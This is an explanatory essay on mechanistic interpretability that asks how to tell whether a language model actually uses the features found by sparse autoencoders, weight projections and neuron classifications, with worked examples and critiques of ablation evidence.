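# How to Tell Whether a Model Uses the Features That Interpretability Methods Find: Weight Alignment, Activation and Intervention

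## What does it mean for a model to represent, activate and use a feature?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network computes by studying its internals. Training sets the network's weights, and researchers look for structure in the result. In language models, much of this search is for features, which are properties of the input or the coming output, such as "this text is in French", that the model represents internally. The search usually yields a list of directions (vectors in the space of the model's internal activity), each with a label. A label like "French" can be right in more than one sense, and evidence that it is right in one sense may not support the others.

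There is no agreed definition of a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) considers three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. It is written with the third in mind and acknowledges that this definition is slightly circular. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) still lists the nature of features among the field's most significant open questions. The word is usable in a loose sense if one states what kind of evidence supports each use.

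### The residual stream and the logit lens

A transformer, the standard design for language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. A layer contains attention heads, which carry information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel: each head and each MLP reads from it, computes something and adds the result back. In symbols,

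h_next = h + F(h)

where h is the stream before a layer and F(h) is that layer's update. Since layers only add, what an early layer writes stays available to much later ones unless something in between cancels it.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix, which has one column per token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and a further step turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the final vector is a sum of updates, each logit is also a sum. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes a token's logit as the total, over the embedding and all the components, of each one's output multiplied by that token's column. Multiplying a vector by the unembedding matrix is therefore a quick way to find the tokens it directly promotes, which are those with the highest scores.

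The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to an intermediate h, ignoring what the remaining layers add. This can mislead badly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared the lens's average token distribution with the model's own in GPT-Neo-2.7B and found a gap of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, because the lens systematically favoured some vocabulary items. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token. The paper's tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, which reduces both the bias and the prediction error. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, used the plain lens only on the last ten layers and treated its output as a sign of what is decodable rather than as direct causal evidence.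 That seems right, since later layers may use a vector in ways the unembedding would not reveal.

### Neurons and superposition

A neuron in an MLP has a vector of reading weights, w_in, and a vector of writing weights, w_out. The reading weights determine what the neuron responds to, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls them pattern detectors. In the simplest design, the neuron's activation is a = σ(w_in·x + b), where x is the vector that the MLP receives, b is a bias and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron then adds a·w_out to the stream.

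Some neurons represent a single feature, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions can have only n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, the slight overlaps between their directions rarely cause problems. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented only the two most important ones, each on its own axis. At 80% sparsity, it represented four as antipodal pairs (two features sharing an axis with opposite signs), and at 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

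Representing more features than there are dimensions makes the features interfere with each other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features, represented by unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, projecting onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the features are recovered exactly. But if all three are present at equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, and no method can distinguish that input from one with no features present.

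Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons and both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much superposition and rotation each contribute to the polysemantic neurons of a trained model. Much feature-finding work still assumes superposition, and its best-known tool makes little sense without it.

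### Sparse autoencoders

That tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. For an activation vector x it computes

z = σ(x·W_enc + b)

x̂ = z·W_dec + b_dec

Here z is a long list of numbers, mostly zeros, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Each entry of z is the value of one latent, the usual name for a unit of an SAE. Latent i's encoder direction e_i is a column of W_enc, and its decoder direction d_i is a row of W_dec. The latent takes the value z_i = σ(x·e_i + b_i) and adds z_i·d_i to the reconstruction. The selection rule σ may be a ReLU or something like TopK, which keeps the few largest values and sets the others to zero. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂. With a ReLU, it also penalises the size of z, which pushes most latents to zero on any given input.

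In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues call SAE latents "features". Many researchers now say "latent" instead because, as Sharkey and colleagues explain, "feature" already refers to several different ideas. "Latent" also avoids assuming that a unit of the SAE corresponds to anything in the model, which has to be shown.

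The two equations don't require e_i and d_i to point the same way. The encoder direction, the bias and the selection rule determine when a latent fires, and the decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Researchers often use cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, to judge whether an SAE has found a known feature. They usually compare the feature's direction with decoder directions. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, objects that this measures the geometry of reconstruction and doesn't show whether the latent ever fires.

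### Geometry, activity and use

So a researcher who says "latent 4,012 is the French feature" may be making any of these claims:

- Geometry: the latent's direction matches something, such as a known direction for French or the unembedding column of a French word.
- Activity: the latent fires when the text is French.
- Use: the model's later computation changes if one removes the latent's contribution or adds to it.

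We can check a latent's geometry by comparing its weight vector with a reference direction. To see whether the latent is active, we need to run the model on inputs, and to test whether the model uses it, we need to intervene. The two basic interventions are ablation, which removes the latent's contribution during a run, and steering, which adds the latent's direction or forces the latent on. In both cases, we measure what changes.

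Templeton and colleagues tested their own latents for activity and use separately. They asked whether the concept is reliably present when the latent fires, and whether intervening on the latent produces relevant behaviour. Their activity test does not check the converse, whether the latent fires whenever the concept is present, and a latent can pass either of these two checks and fail the other. Shi and colleagues propose a finer scale of six levels, from "some decoder can extract information about the feature" to "the account predicts the results of new interventions". They warn that meeting one level does not imply meeting those below it. The same is true of geometry, activity and use, as two hand-built examples show.

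Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions. The first measures how French a text is and the second how much it resembles a recipe, so the direction for French is (1, 0). Suppose also that every French text in the sample is a recipe and gives the vector x = (4, 3). An SAE with ReLU and no biases has two latents:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Cosine of decoder with French | Value on (4, 3) |
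|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −2) | (1, 0) | 1.0 | ReLU(4 − 6) = 0 |
| B | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | ReLU(3.2 + 1.8) = 5 |

Latent B alone writes 5·(0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3), a perfect reconstruction. A search of the decoder for French will pick latent A, whose cosine with the French direction is 1, even though A is silent on every French text in the sample. This can happen without A's odd encoder direction. Suppose A's encoder is (1, 0), which also points straight at French, and a selection rule keeps only the largest value. A then scores 4 and B scores 5, so A stays at zero. Bal found matched latents that never fired even in a well-trained SAE, although the SAE was trained on a toy model.

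In the other example, the latent is active but the model doesn't use it. The stream and texts are the same, but the latent, C, has encoder and decoder directions that are both (1, 0). It fires at 4 on every French text and at 0 on texts with no French in them. The rest of the model consists of a single neuron with reading weights (0, 1) and writing weights (0, 1), and an unembedding with a column (0, 1) for the token "flour" and a column (0, −1) for "court". On x = (4, 3), the neuron's activation is 3, the stream becomes (4, 6), and the logits are 6 for "flour" and −6 for "court". Ablating C changes x to (0, 3). The neuron's activation is still 3, the stream becomes (0, 6), and the logits don't change. Steering with C doesn't change them either, at any strength, because no later weight reads the first coordinate. If the neuron's reading weights were (1, 1) instead, the same ablation would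 lower the logit for "flour" from 10 to 6.

In real transformers, even an unread direction can have a small effect, because the stream is rescaled before each component reads it, and deleting a large part of the stream therefore makes the rest somewhat larger. But directions that are close to unread do occur in practice. Shi and colleagues describe a case from 2024 work by Braun and colleagues, in which an ordinary SAE had 593 latents near one direction along which activations varied a great deal. After the first token, replacing the model's value along that direction with the value from another input barely changed the output. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output and later activations had only two latents near that direction. Shi and colleagues also point out that suitable random, untrained MLPs already make the logical AND of any two input features readable, so a successful readout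 can detect a function that training never led the model to use.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Suppose, in the French example, that two models produce identical vectors at the layer under study, but the later neuron's reading weights are (0, 1) in the first model and (1, 1) in the second. French then affects only the second model's output. But an SAE trained on those vectors with the same settings and random seed would be identical for both models. No method that looks only at the activations of a single layer could tell the two models apart, however well it reconstructs those activations.

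Features of the activations, which account for the statistical structure of the vectors at a layer, are distinct from features of the model, which the model's computation uses. The two can differ for several reasons. One is that activations are transformed inputs, so they carry regularities of the data that the model never learned to use. For example, if a model receives pairs of numbers that lie on an intricate curve, but treats the two numbers as unrelated, the curve will still show up in its activations.

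Training an SAE to be sparse can also make it learn features that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model sees red and blue squares and circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents can describe each input with two active latents (blue, square) or with one (blue square). The second option is sparser, so training favours it, and the SAE learns combinations that no later layer reads as single features.

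Computation also produces activity that the rest of the model doesn't use. Suppose ten neurons together approximate the square of a number. Later weights use only one direction in the neurons' ten-dimensional space, the weighted sum that gives the answer. The other nine dimensions still vary with the input and may look meaningful to someone who inspects them.

Sharkey and colleagues point out that SAEs decompose the activations that go into and come out of a network's mechanisms, but do not describe the mechanisms themselves.

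Activations alone cannot establish which features a model uses, because two models can have matching activations but different later weights. The colour-and-shape case and similar thought experiments illustrate this, but they do not show whether one latent in a hundred is an artefact or ninety. Nor do they count against a latent if intervening on it has produced a specific, relevant change, which is evidence about the model regardless of how the direction was found. The argument applies most strongly to the inference from "this direction explains the activations well" to "the model computes with this direction". Templeton and colleagues acknowledged this problem with their own dictionaries, writing that they lacked rigorous methods for checking whether the features captured the model's computations.

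One response is to use information from outside the layer. Researchers can train the dictionary on its effect on the model's output, as in the two-latent result above, or train it to predict an MLP's output from its input rather than to reconstruct the input. They can also examine the weights, which contain the downstream connections that activations leave out. The weights, however, don't include the texts that the model reads. Latent A's directions are the same for every text, but whether A fires for French depends on whether the French texts are recipes.

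## How are SAE latents selected from the weights alone, and what does a high cosine show?

Researchers can select latents by their weights without using any text. They multiply a trained SAE's encoder or decoder directions by the model's own weight matrices and rank the latents by the result. For an SAE with 16,384 latents and a model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, one matrix product scores all 4.2 billion latent-token pairs, including those for latents that fire too rarely to appear in an ordinary sample. These scores are purely geometric, and how much they predict about the model when it runs is a separate question.

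### Matching latents to tokens

Most weight-based criteria compare latents with tokens, since the model's own weights supply a direction for every token. Write v_t for token t's row in the embedding table and u_t for its column in the unembedding matrix. There are then two cosines to look at:

cos(e_i, v_t) and cos(d_i, u_t)

If the first cosine is high, the token's embedding pushes latent i towards firing. If the second is high, the latent directly promotes the token when it fires. GPT-2 and the Gemma models use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding (tied embeddings), so v_t and u_t are the same vector. Llama-3.1 has separate matrices, so a latent can match a token in one but not the other.

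A latent may match a dozen tokens about equally well. To find latents devoted to a single token, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, compare the decoder direction with every token embedding, take the two highest cosines, c₁ and c₂, and compute

gap = (c₁ − c₂) / c₁

Cosines of 0.50 and 0.20 give a gap of 0.6, while 0.50 and 0.48 give 0.04. A latent is kept if its gap is above the 99th percentile for its layer and its c₁ is above 0.2.

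Another approach is to measure how concentrated the token scores are. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p ln p, is 0 if one token has all the probability and ln 100, or about 4.61, if 100 tokens share it equally. Unlike a cosine, entropy depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling them all lowers the entropy even though the latent's direction hasn't changed.

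All of these criteria find latents tied to vocabulary. A latent for sarcasm might match no token, and its low scores would not be evidence against it.

### The encoder–decoder alignment score

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, propose a criterion that needs no tokens, the inner product of a latent's own two directions:

a_i = e_i·d_i

Their motivation is a toy case in which one latent with no bias must reconstruct a single vector x perfectly. The latent can only output multiples of d, so x = αd for some number α. The latent's value must equal α, so α = e·x = α(e·d), and therefore e·d = 1. They prefer the inner product to the cosine because it matches a symmetry of SAE training. Doubling the encoder direction and halving the decoder direction changes neither the reconstruction nor a_i. Shrinking the encoder alone changes a_i but not the cosine.

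In pretrained SAEs for Pythia-70M, Llama 3 8B and Gemma-2-2B, the alignment scores formed two groups, with many latents near 1 and a substantial number near 0. Brzozowski and Chung conjecture that latents near or below zero are artefacts of training. As evidence, they report that in SAEs trained on a small Pythia model, the alignment score correlated at r = 0.65 with maximum cosine similarity (MCS), the cosine between a latent and its closest counterpart in a larger SAE. MCS scores also have two peaks, near 0.3 and near 1, and *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* speculates that the upper group contains the real features. The alignment score also correlated, at r = 0.32, with autointerpretability, a rating of how well a language model can explain when the latent fires.

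Squaring these correlations shows that a linear fit explains 42% of the variance for MCS, which is also a geometric measure, but only 10% for autointerpretability, which involves activations.

The score also doesn't measure which inputs a latent fires on. In the hand-built French example, latent A never fires on French, but its alignment score is (1, −2)·(1, 0) = 1, the ideal value. Latent B, which does fire on French, has the same score.

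High alignment can even be a sign of a dead latent, one that never or almost never fires. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) initialised each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. In their SAEs for GPT-2 small, the latents whose two directions still had a cosine near 0.9 after training were almost exactly those that never fired strongly. Latents that rarely fire probably keep their initial alignment because they receive little training. Using the score as a filter therefore requires knowing how the SAE was initialised.

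There is better evidence for cosines between the latents of different SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) matches latents from two GPT-2 SAEs, with 768 and 1,536 latents, and finds that decoder cosines above 0.5 closely track the similarity of the latents' activations (R² = 0.87). So if two SAEs learn nearly the same decoder direction from the same model, the two latents tend to fire together. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also favours decoder cosines for spotting redundant latents, arguing that encoder directions are shaped more by sparsity pressure than by meaning. But this evidence only covers pairs in which both latents come from trained SAEs. A token embedding has no encoder, so a match between a latent and a token can't be checked by comparing two sets of activations.

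### How high a cosine arises by chance

With 50,000 tokens to choose from, even a meaningless direction will have a best match. We can estimate how good that match would be by treating each token's direction as random in d dimensions. Its cosine with the latent's fixed direction is then one coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of the vector's d coordinates sum to 1 and have equal averages, so each averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, and for large d it is close to normally distributed.

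The chance that a normal variable exceeds its mean by k standard deviations falls roughly as e^(−k²/2). Among N random tokens, about N·e^(−k²/2) will exceed that level, and the best match lies roughly where this number drops to one:

N·e^(−k²/2) = 1, so k = √(2 ln N)

Multiplying k by the standard deviation gives

largest cosine ≈ √(2 ln N / d)

| Model | Dimensions (d) | Tokens (N) | Standard deviation | Largest cosine by chance |
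|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 50,257 | 0.036 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 256,000 | 0.021 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 128,256 | 0.016 | 0.08 |

The formula slightly overestimates the best match because it ignores a factor that makes the distribution's tail thinner. For GPT-2 small, the average best match expected from noise is nearer 0.15. Vocabulary size has little effect because it sits inside a logarithm, but model width has a large effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, which is wider, a best match of 0.15 is more than nine standard deviations from zero.

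Searching a whole dictionary makes it more likely that some latents will have a high cosine with a token by chance. Among 24,576 random directions in GPT-2 small, about 14 would have a cosine above 0.2 with some token, so the fixed cut-off of 0.2 would not quite exclude chance matches by itself. In Gemma-2-2B, the expected number is effectively zero.

Real embeddings aren't random, though, and their clustering tends to raise the chance level. If every embedding has a cosine of 0.3 with some common direction, a latent with a cosine of 0.5 to that direction gains about 0.15 in cosine with every token. If the embeddings and latents of GPT-2 small both spread over only 200 of the 768 dimensions, 200 replaces d in the formula, and the chance level rises from 0.17 to 0.33.

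Clustering also means that a random direction can produce a neat list of related tokens, so such a list is weaker evidence than it looks. If the tokens " cat" and "Cat" have a cosine of 0.7, a random direction whose best match is " cat" has roughly a one-in-five chance of having "Cat" among its top ten tokens, compared with one in 5,000 for an arbitrary token. A better baseline would keep the model's actual embeddings, draw random directions with the same covariance as the decoder directions, and count how often they produce equally high cosines and equally neat lists.

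Percentile cut-offs adapt to the clustering because they compare latents with one another. But a 99th-percentile rule on the gap selects 1% of the latents in any dictionary, even one made of noise. The rule therefore sets how many latents to study, and separate evidence is needed to show that they are special.

### Four projections from the weights

The strongest case for starting from weights comes from Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* They multiply a latent's encoder and decoder directions by four of the model's own matrices:

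| Projection | Formula | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder–embedding | e_i·W_Eᵀ | Which input tokens help to switch the latent on |
| Decoder–unembedding | FinalNorm(d_i)·W_U | Which output tokens the latent promotes |
| Query | AttnNorm(d_i)·W_Q | What the latent's position looks for in the next layer |
| Key | AttnNorm(d_i)·W_K | How strongly other positions attend to the latent's position |

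W_E and W_U are the embedding and unembedding matrices, and W_Q and W_K belong to one attention head in the next layer. FinalNorm and AttnNorm are the rescaling steps that the model applies before the unembedding and before attention. The projections are approximate because these steps are applied here to a single decoder direction, whereas in a real run they are applied to the whole residual stream. For the attention scores in Gemma-2-9B, leaving out the normalisation barely changed the ranking of latents (average rank correlations were 0.88 to 0.98). This suggests that the approximation mostly preserves the order of the latents, but it is weaker evidence about the size of their scores.

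The first two projections give each latent a score for every token. Liu and Deng call a latent "semantic" if its scores pass three tests, which they picked from 23 candidates:

- Levenshtein similarity measures how alike the top ten tokens are in spelling. For each pair of tokens, it is 1 minus the number of single-character edits that turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer token. "Trust" and "mistrust" differ by three insertions, so their similarity is 1 − 3/8, or about 0.63. The latent's score is the average over all 45 pairs.
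- Cosine similarity is the average cosine between the embeddings of the same ten tokens.
- Top-100 entropy is the entropy of the softmax over the 100 highest scores, and it has to be low.

One latent that passed, from layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, had "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust" among its top tokens. Another had "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". The spelling test makes latents like the second harder to find, because "ice" and "freezer" have a Levenshtein similarity of only 0.14. "Semantic" here refers only to latents whose top tokens form a tight cluster, preferably with similar spellings.

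None of the three measures has a natural cut-off, so Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median for one reference layer and apply it to every other layer. For the decoder–unembedding projection, the reference layer is two-thirds of the way through the model. In Gemma-2-9B, a latent needs an average token cosine of at least 0.33 and an entropy of at most 0.55, while in Llama-3.1-8B the thresholds are 0.09 and 2.91. For the encoder projection, the entropy limit in Gemma-2-9B is 4.6050 and the maximum possible is 4.6052, so a latent can pass with almost perfectly flat scores. This is probably because the encoder projection skips normalisation and its raw scores are small.

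With these thresholds, an average of 25.6% of latents per layer in Gemma-2-9B pass all three tests for the decoder–unembedding projection. Moving the thresholds to the 25th percentile raises the share to 50.5%, and moving them to the 75th lowers it to 10.0%. Because the share depends largely on the percentile chosen, the data don't show that a quarter of the latents are semantic. The way the share varies across layers depends much less on that choice.

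Liu and Deng also compared their labels with judgements from the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct. For each model and projection, they sampled 1,000 latents that passed all three tests and 1,000 that failed all three from each of eight layers. They gave Llama each latent's top five tokens, without its label, and asked whether the tokens expressed one coherent meaning. Agreement was about 90 to 94%. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.80 to 0.87.

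This is good evidence that three formulas that take little compute can replace a reader of token lists. The task was easier than the general case because the sample left out every latent that passed only one or two tests. The judge also read tokens from the same projection that the formulas score. It didn't see when any latent fires, so its agreement with the formulas can't confirm that the latents detect or promote those tokens when the model runs.

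### Do the predicted effects occur?

Liu and Deng then ablated 100 latents that had passed the decoder–unembedding tests in each of eight layers of Gemma-2-9B and eight of Llama-3.1-8B. For each latent, they took the text on which it fires most strongly from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE latents, and cut the text off at the token where the latent peaks. They then set the latent to zero, which subtracts z_i·d_i from the residual stream, and measured the change in the next-token logit of the latent's top-scoring token. As a control, they ablated a latent that failed all three tests, fired at the same position and had a decoder direction within 5% of the same length. Between 51 and 99 of the 100 latents in each layer had such a match.

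The semantic latent changed the logit more than its control did in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for controls. Semantic latents also changed the output distribution as a whole more, with a median KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another) of 0.02 to 0.38, compared with at most 0.005 for controls.

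These are large and consistent differences, but a rough formula for the direct part of the effect shows that some of the gap comes from the design:

change in logit ≈ −z_i · (d_i·u_t) / s

Here s is the rescaling before the unembedding. The control matches the semantic latent in the length of d_i but not in the activation z_i. Each semantic latent was at its highest recorded activation, while its control was only known to be active at that position. If the semantic latent's value was 40 and the control's was 2, ablating the semantic latent removed a much longer vector, so the effects would differ even if token alignment didn't matter. The comparison also ignores the direction of the change, so a rise in the token's logit after ablation would count in the latent's favour.

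The choice of token also matters, because each pair's readout was the token that the semantic latent's decoder matches best, and the control had no particular connection to it. Only one layer follows layer 40 of Gemma-2-9B, so removing a vector that points at a token's unembedding column there will almost inevitably lower that token's logit. Layer 40 has the largest median, 7.1. The median at layer 5 is only 1.4, but it is more informative because 36 later layers could have cancelled or replaced the latent's contribution. The KL results also help because they don't depend on the choice of token, though the objection about activation strength still applies to them.

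Cho and colleagues partly address that objection by matching controls to within a factor of two on mean activation. Ablating single-token latents still lowered their token's logit significantly more than ablating controls in 178 of 208 tests across layers and SAEs. Among the control latents in Gemma-2-2B, however, a higher cosine with the token was not associated with a larger effect (rank correlation −0.02). Alignment may therefore be informative mainly at the top of its range, and a cosine of 0.2 need not predict twice the effect of a cosine of 0.1.

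### Effects on attention

Weight-based selection can also find latents that have no clear token but influence where the model attends. An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector at each position. The score between a query and a key is their dot product divided by √d_head, where d_head is the dimension of both vectors. A softmax then turns each query's scores into weights that sum to 1. Liu and Deng simulated this with latents in place of positions, so that latent i's query produced a distribution of attention over the keys of every latent in the dictionary.

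Liu and Deng called a latent a query specialist if, in at least one head, its top ten keys received more than 95% of its attention. They called it a key hub if the ten queries that attended to it most gave it more than 25% of their attention on average. Across layers, 54% of latents in Gemma-2-9B were query specialists and 6% were key hubs, compared with 10% and under 1% in Llama-3.1-8B. In this simulation the whole dictionary competes for attention, which never happens with real text because only a small fraction of latents is active at once. Liu and Deng suggest that Llama's larger dictionary may explain part of the difference between the models, because it makes it harder for any single latent to dominate.

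The ablations were similar to those for tokens. Removing a query specialist changed the attention pattern of the predicted head by a median KL divergence of 0.010 to 0.246, against at most 0.0017 for controls, and the specialist had the larger effect in 93 to 100% of pairs. Key hubs had a larger effect than their controls in 88 to 98% of pairs, but their absolute effects were small, with a median change of 0.01 to 0.29 percentage points in the average attention from later positions. The controls again matched the latents' decoder length but not their activation. Even so, these results support the weight-based approach in a way the late-layer logits can't. A criterion based on tokens would miss many of these latents, and the weights predicted which head in the next layer to examine.

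### Aligned latents and active latents

In all of these experiments, Liu and Deng ablated each latent on a text that strongly activates it, because ablating a latent whose value is zero changes nothing. In the formula for the logit change, d_i·u_t comes from the weights and z_i depends on the text. The experiments show that when z_i is large, the decoder's alignment predicts which token's logit will change. They cannot show that an aligned latent will fire on any given text, or on most texts that contain its concept.

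The sampling also leaves out the latents for which this matters most. A latent that never fires (a dead latent) has no text that activates it most strongly, so it cannot enter the ablation experiment, but its weights still enter the screen. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports dead-latent rates from under 5% to over 95% across language, vision, protein and genomic models. Training could produce an SAE with no dead latents for every language model in that set, but most latents were dead in the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

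The encoder–embedding projection predicts which tokens make a latent fire. Liu and Deng acknowledge that ablation can't test this prediction, because zeroing a latent removes its output but doesn't show what activated it. They rely instead on the judge's agreement, which concerns only the token list. The direct test is to run the model on the predicted tokens and record the latent's value. Cho and colleagues ran a similar check on latents chosen by decoder alignment in Llama-3.1-8B, and all 2,872 fired on their token at least once in 4,096 sequences. So a strict geometric screen can yield latents that are alive and respond to the right token. However, a latent could pass this check even if it failed to fire on 999 of every 1,000 occurrences of its token.

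## Do a neuron's weights show what it does when it fires?

An SAE latent with a ReLU is either inactive or adds a positive multiple of its decoder direction, so its weights determine the direction of its effect whenever it fires. MLP neurons in most current language models are less predictable. Llama, Gemma and OLMo all use gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so the same neuron can add its writing vector to the residual stream on one text and subtract it on another.

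### The gated neuron

A gated neuron has two vectors of reading weights, w_gate and w_in, and one vector of writing weights, w_out. It adds

act(w_gate·x) · (w_in·x) · w_out

to the residual stream, where x is the stream after normalisation. The product of the first two factors is the neuron's activation. In Llama and OLMo, act is the Swish function, t / (1 + e^(−t)), and in Gemma it is the similar GELU. Swish is close to t when t is large and positive, and close to 0 when t is large and negative. In between it dips below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28 near t = −1.3. So a gate that looks closed may still let a little through, with the sign reversed.

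### Classifying neurons by three cosines

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, classify neurons by whether they write along a direction that they also read. Flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves a neuron's behaviour unchanged. The sign of cos(w_in, w_out) survives this flip and is therefore meaningful, but for cos(w_gate, w_out) only the size matters. Treating any cosine beyond ±0.5 as different from zero gives six classes:

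| cos(w_in, w_out) | Gate aligned with output (either sign) | Gate not aligned with output |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| In between | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

Suppose a direction in the stream represents the prediction that the next word is "review". A typical enrichment neuron reads that direction and writes more of it, while a depletion neuron reads it and writes the opposite direction. In the conditional classes, the gate reads something else, such as whether a verb should come next, and the gate's activation scales the neuron's effect on "review". A proportional change neuron writes along its gate direction, and w_in determines how much. An orthogonal output neuron writes along neither of the directions it reads.

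Gerstner and Schütze applied this to 12 gated models and describe Llama-3.2-3B as representative. About 25% of its neurons fall outside the orthogonal output class, and in layers 7 to 11 about half do. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. In the last layers, the few neurons that write along a direction they read are often proportional change or depletion neurons. The median of cos(w_in, w_out) is positive in the early layers of all 12 models and negative at the end.

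A cosine of 0.5 between w_in and w_out is far beyond chance in a model with 3,072 dimensions, but it only loosely describes what a neuron writes, because only a quarter of w_out's squared length lies along w_in. The cut-off also doesn't separate two natural groups, because the scatter plots show no cluster of neurons around zero, and many orthogonal output neurons lean towards enrichment or depletion without reaching 0.5. A lower threshold would therefore raise the 25% figure.

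The first two cosines determine the third, between w_gate and w_in, if they are close to 0 or ±1, but in real neurons they rarely are. For example, if the two reading vectors are perpendicular and w_out points halfway between them, w_out has a cosine of 0.71 with each. The neuron then counts as enrichment, even though it reads two directions and a typical enrichment neuron reads one. Gerstner and Schütze call such neurons "atypical", and five of the six classes have an atypical variant.

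They also warn against assuming that the geometry of the weights matches their meanings. Two perpendicular reading vectors can both have a cosine of 0.71 with the direction for one word, so a neuron whose weights appear to combine two concepts may be detecting the same concept twice. Many neurons in their case studies behaved like this. However, they chose those neurons because they expected to be able to interpret them, and all of them are in the last few layers.

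### The same weights on different inputs

Take a conditional enrichment neuron in two dimensions, with w_gate = (0, 1) and w_in = w_out = (1, 0). The first coordinate of the stream is the evidence for "review" and the second is the evidence that a noun comes next. Ignoring normalisation, the neuron has these effects on four inputs:

| Input x | Swish(w_gate·x) | w_in·x | Activation | First coordinate before and after |
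|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 2.86 | 2 | 5.72 | 2 → 7.72 |
| (2, −1) | −0.27 | 2 | −0.54 | 2 → 1.46 |
| (−2, 3) | 2.86 | −2 | −5.72 | −2 → −7.72 |
| (−2, −1) | −0.27 | −2 | 0.54 | −2 → −1.46 |

The neuron strengthens "review" on the first input and weakens it on the second, although cos(w_in, w_out) is 1 throughout. The sign of the activation doesn't determine the effect either. It is positive on both the first and the last input, but the neuron amplifies what it reads on the first and shrinks it on the last. The weights restrict the neuron to moving the stream along w_out, and the input determines which way and how far. "Enrichment" describes what the neuron does while its gate is open, and how often the gate is open depends on the text and the rest of the model.

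*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) recorded the signs of both reading terms for every neuron in OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens. It found a strong negative correlation between cos(w_in, w_out) and how often the gate is positive. The neurons that look most like enrichment neurons therefore tend to have positive gates least often. When the gate is slightly negative, these neurons weakly do the opposite of what their label suggests.

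*Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) explains the same problem using derivatives. If w_in·x rises by a small amount, the neuron's activation changes by that amount times act(w_gate·x). When the gate usually rests just below zero, this factor is negative on average, so the neuron's typical response to w_in has the opposite sign from what one would infer from the weights. Weights are easier to interpret in models without gates. In the GELU models that Oh and colleagues trained, the average slope of the activation function was positive for nearly every neuron, so the weights alone were enough to determine the sign. In their 405-million-parameter models, 83% of neurons wrote against the direction they responded to.

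One gated neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B activates very differently from what its weights suggest. Its w_out is close to the unembedding of "again", while w_gate and w_in both point away from "again" and have a cosine of about 0.72 with each other. If inputs had no preferred direction, their dot products with w_gate and w_in would have the same sign about 75% of the time, so Gerstner and Schütze expected mostly positive activations. Instead, the gate term was positive and the input term negative on 67.7% of tokens, making the activation negative. This combination would occur on only 12% of tokens if inputs had no preferred direction. The inputs evidently do have preferred directions, which can't be determined from the neuron's three weight vectors alone.

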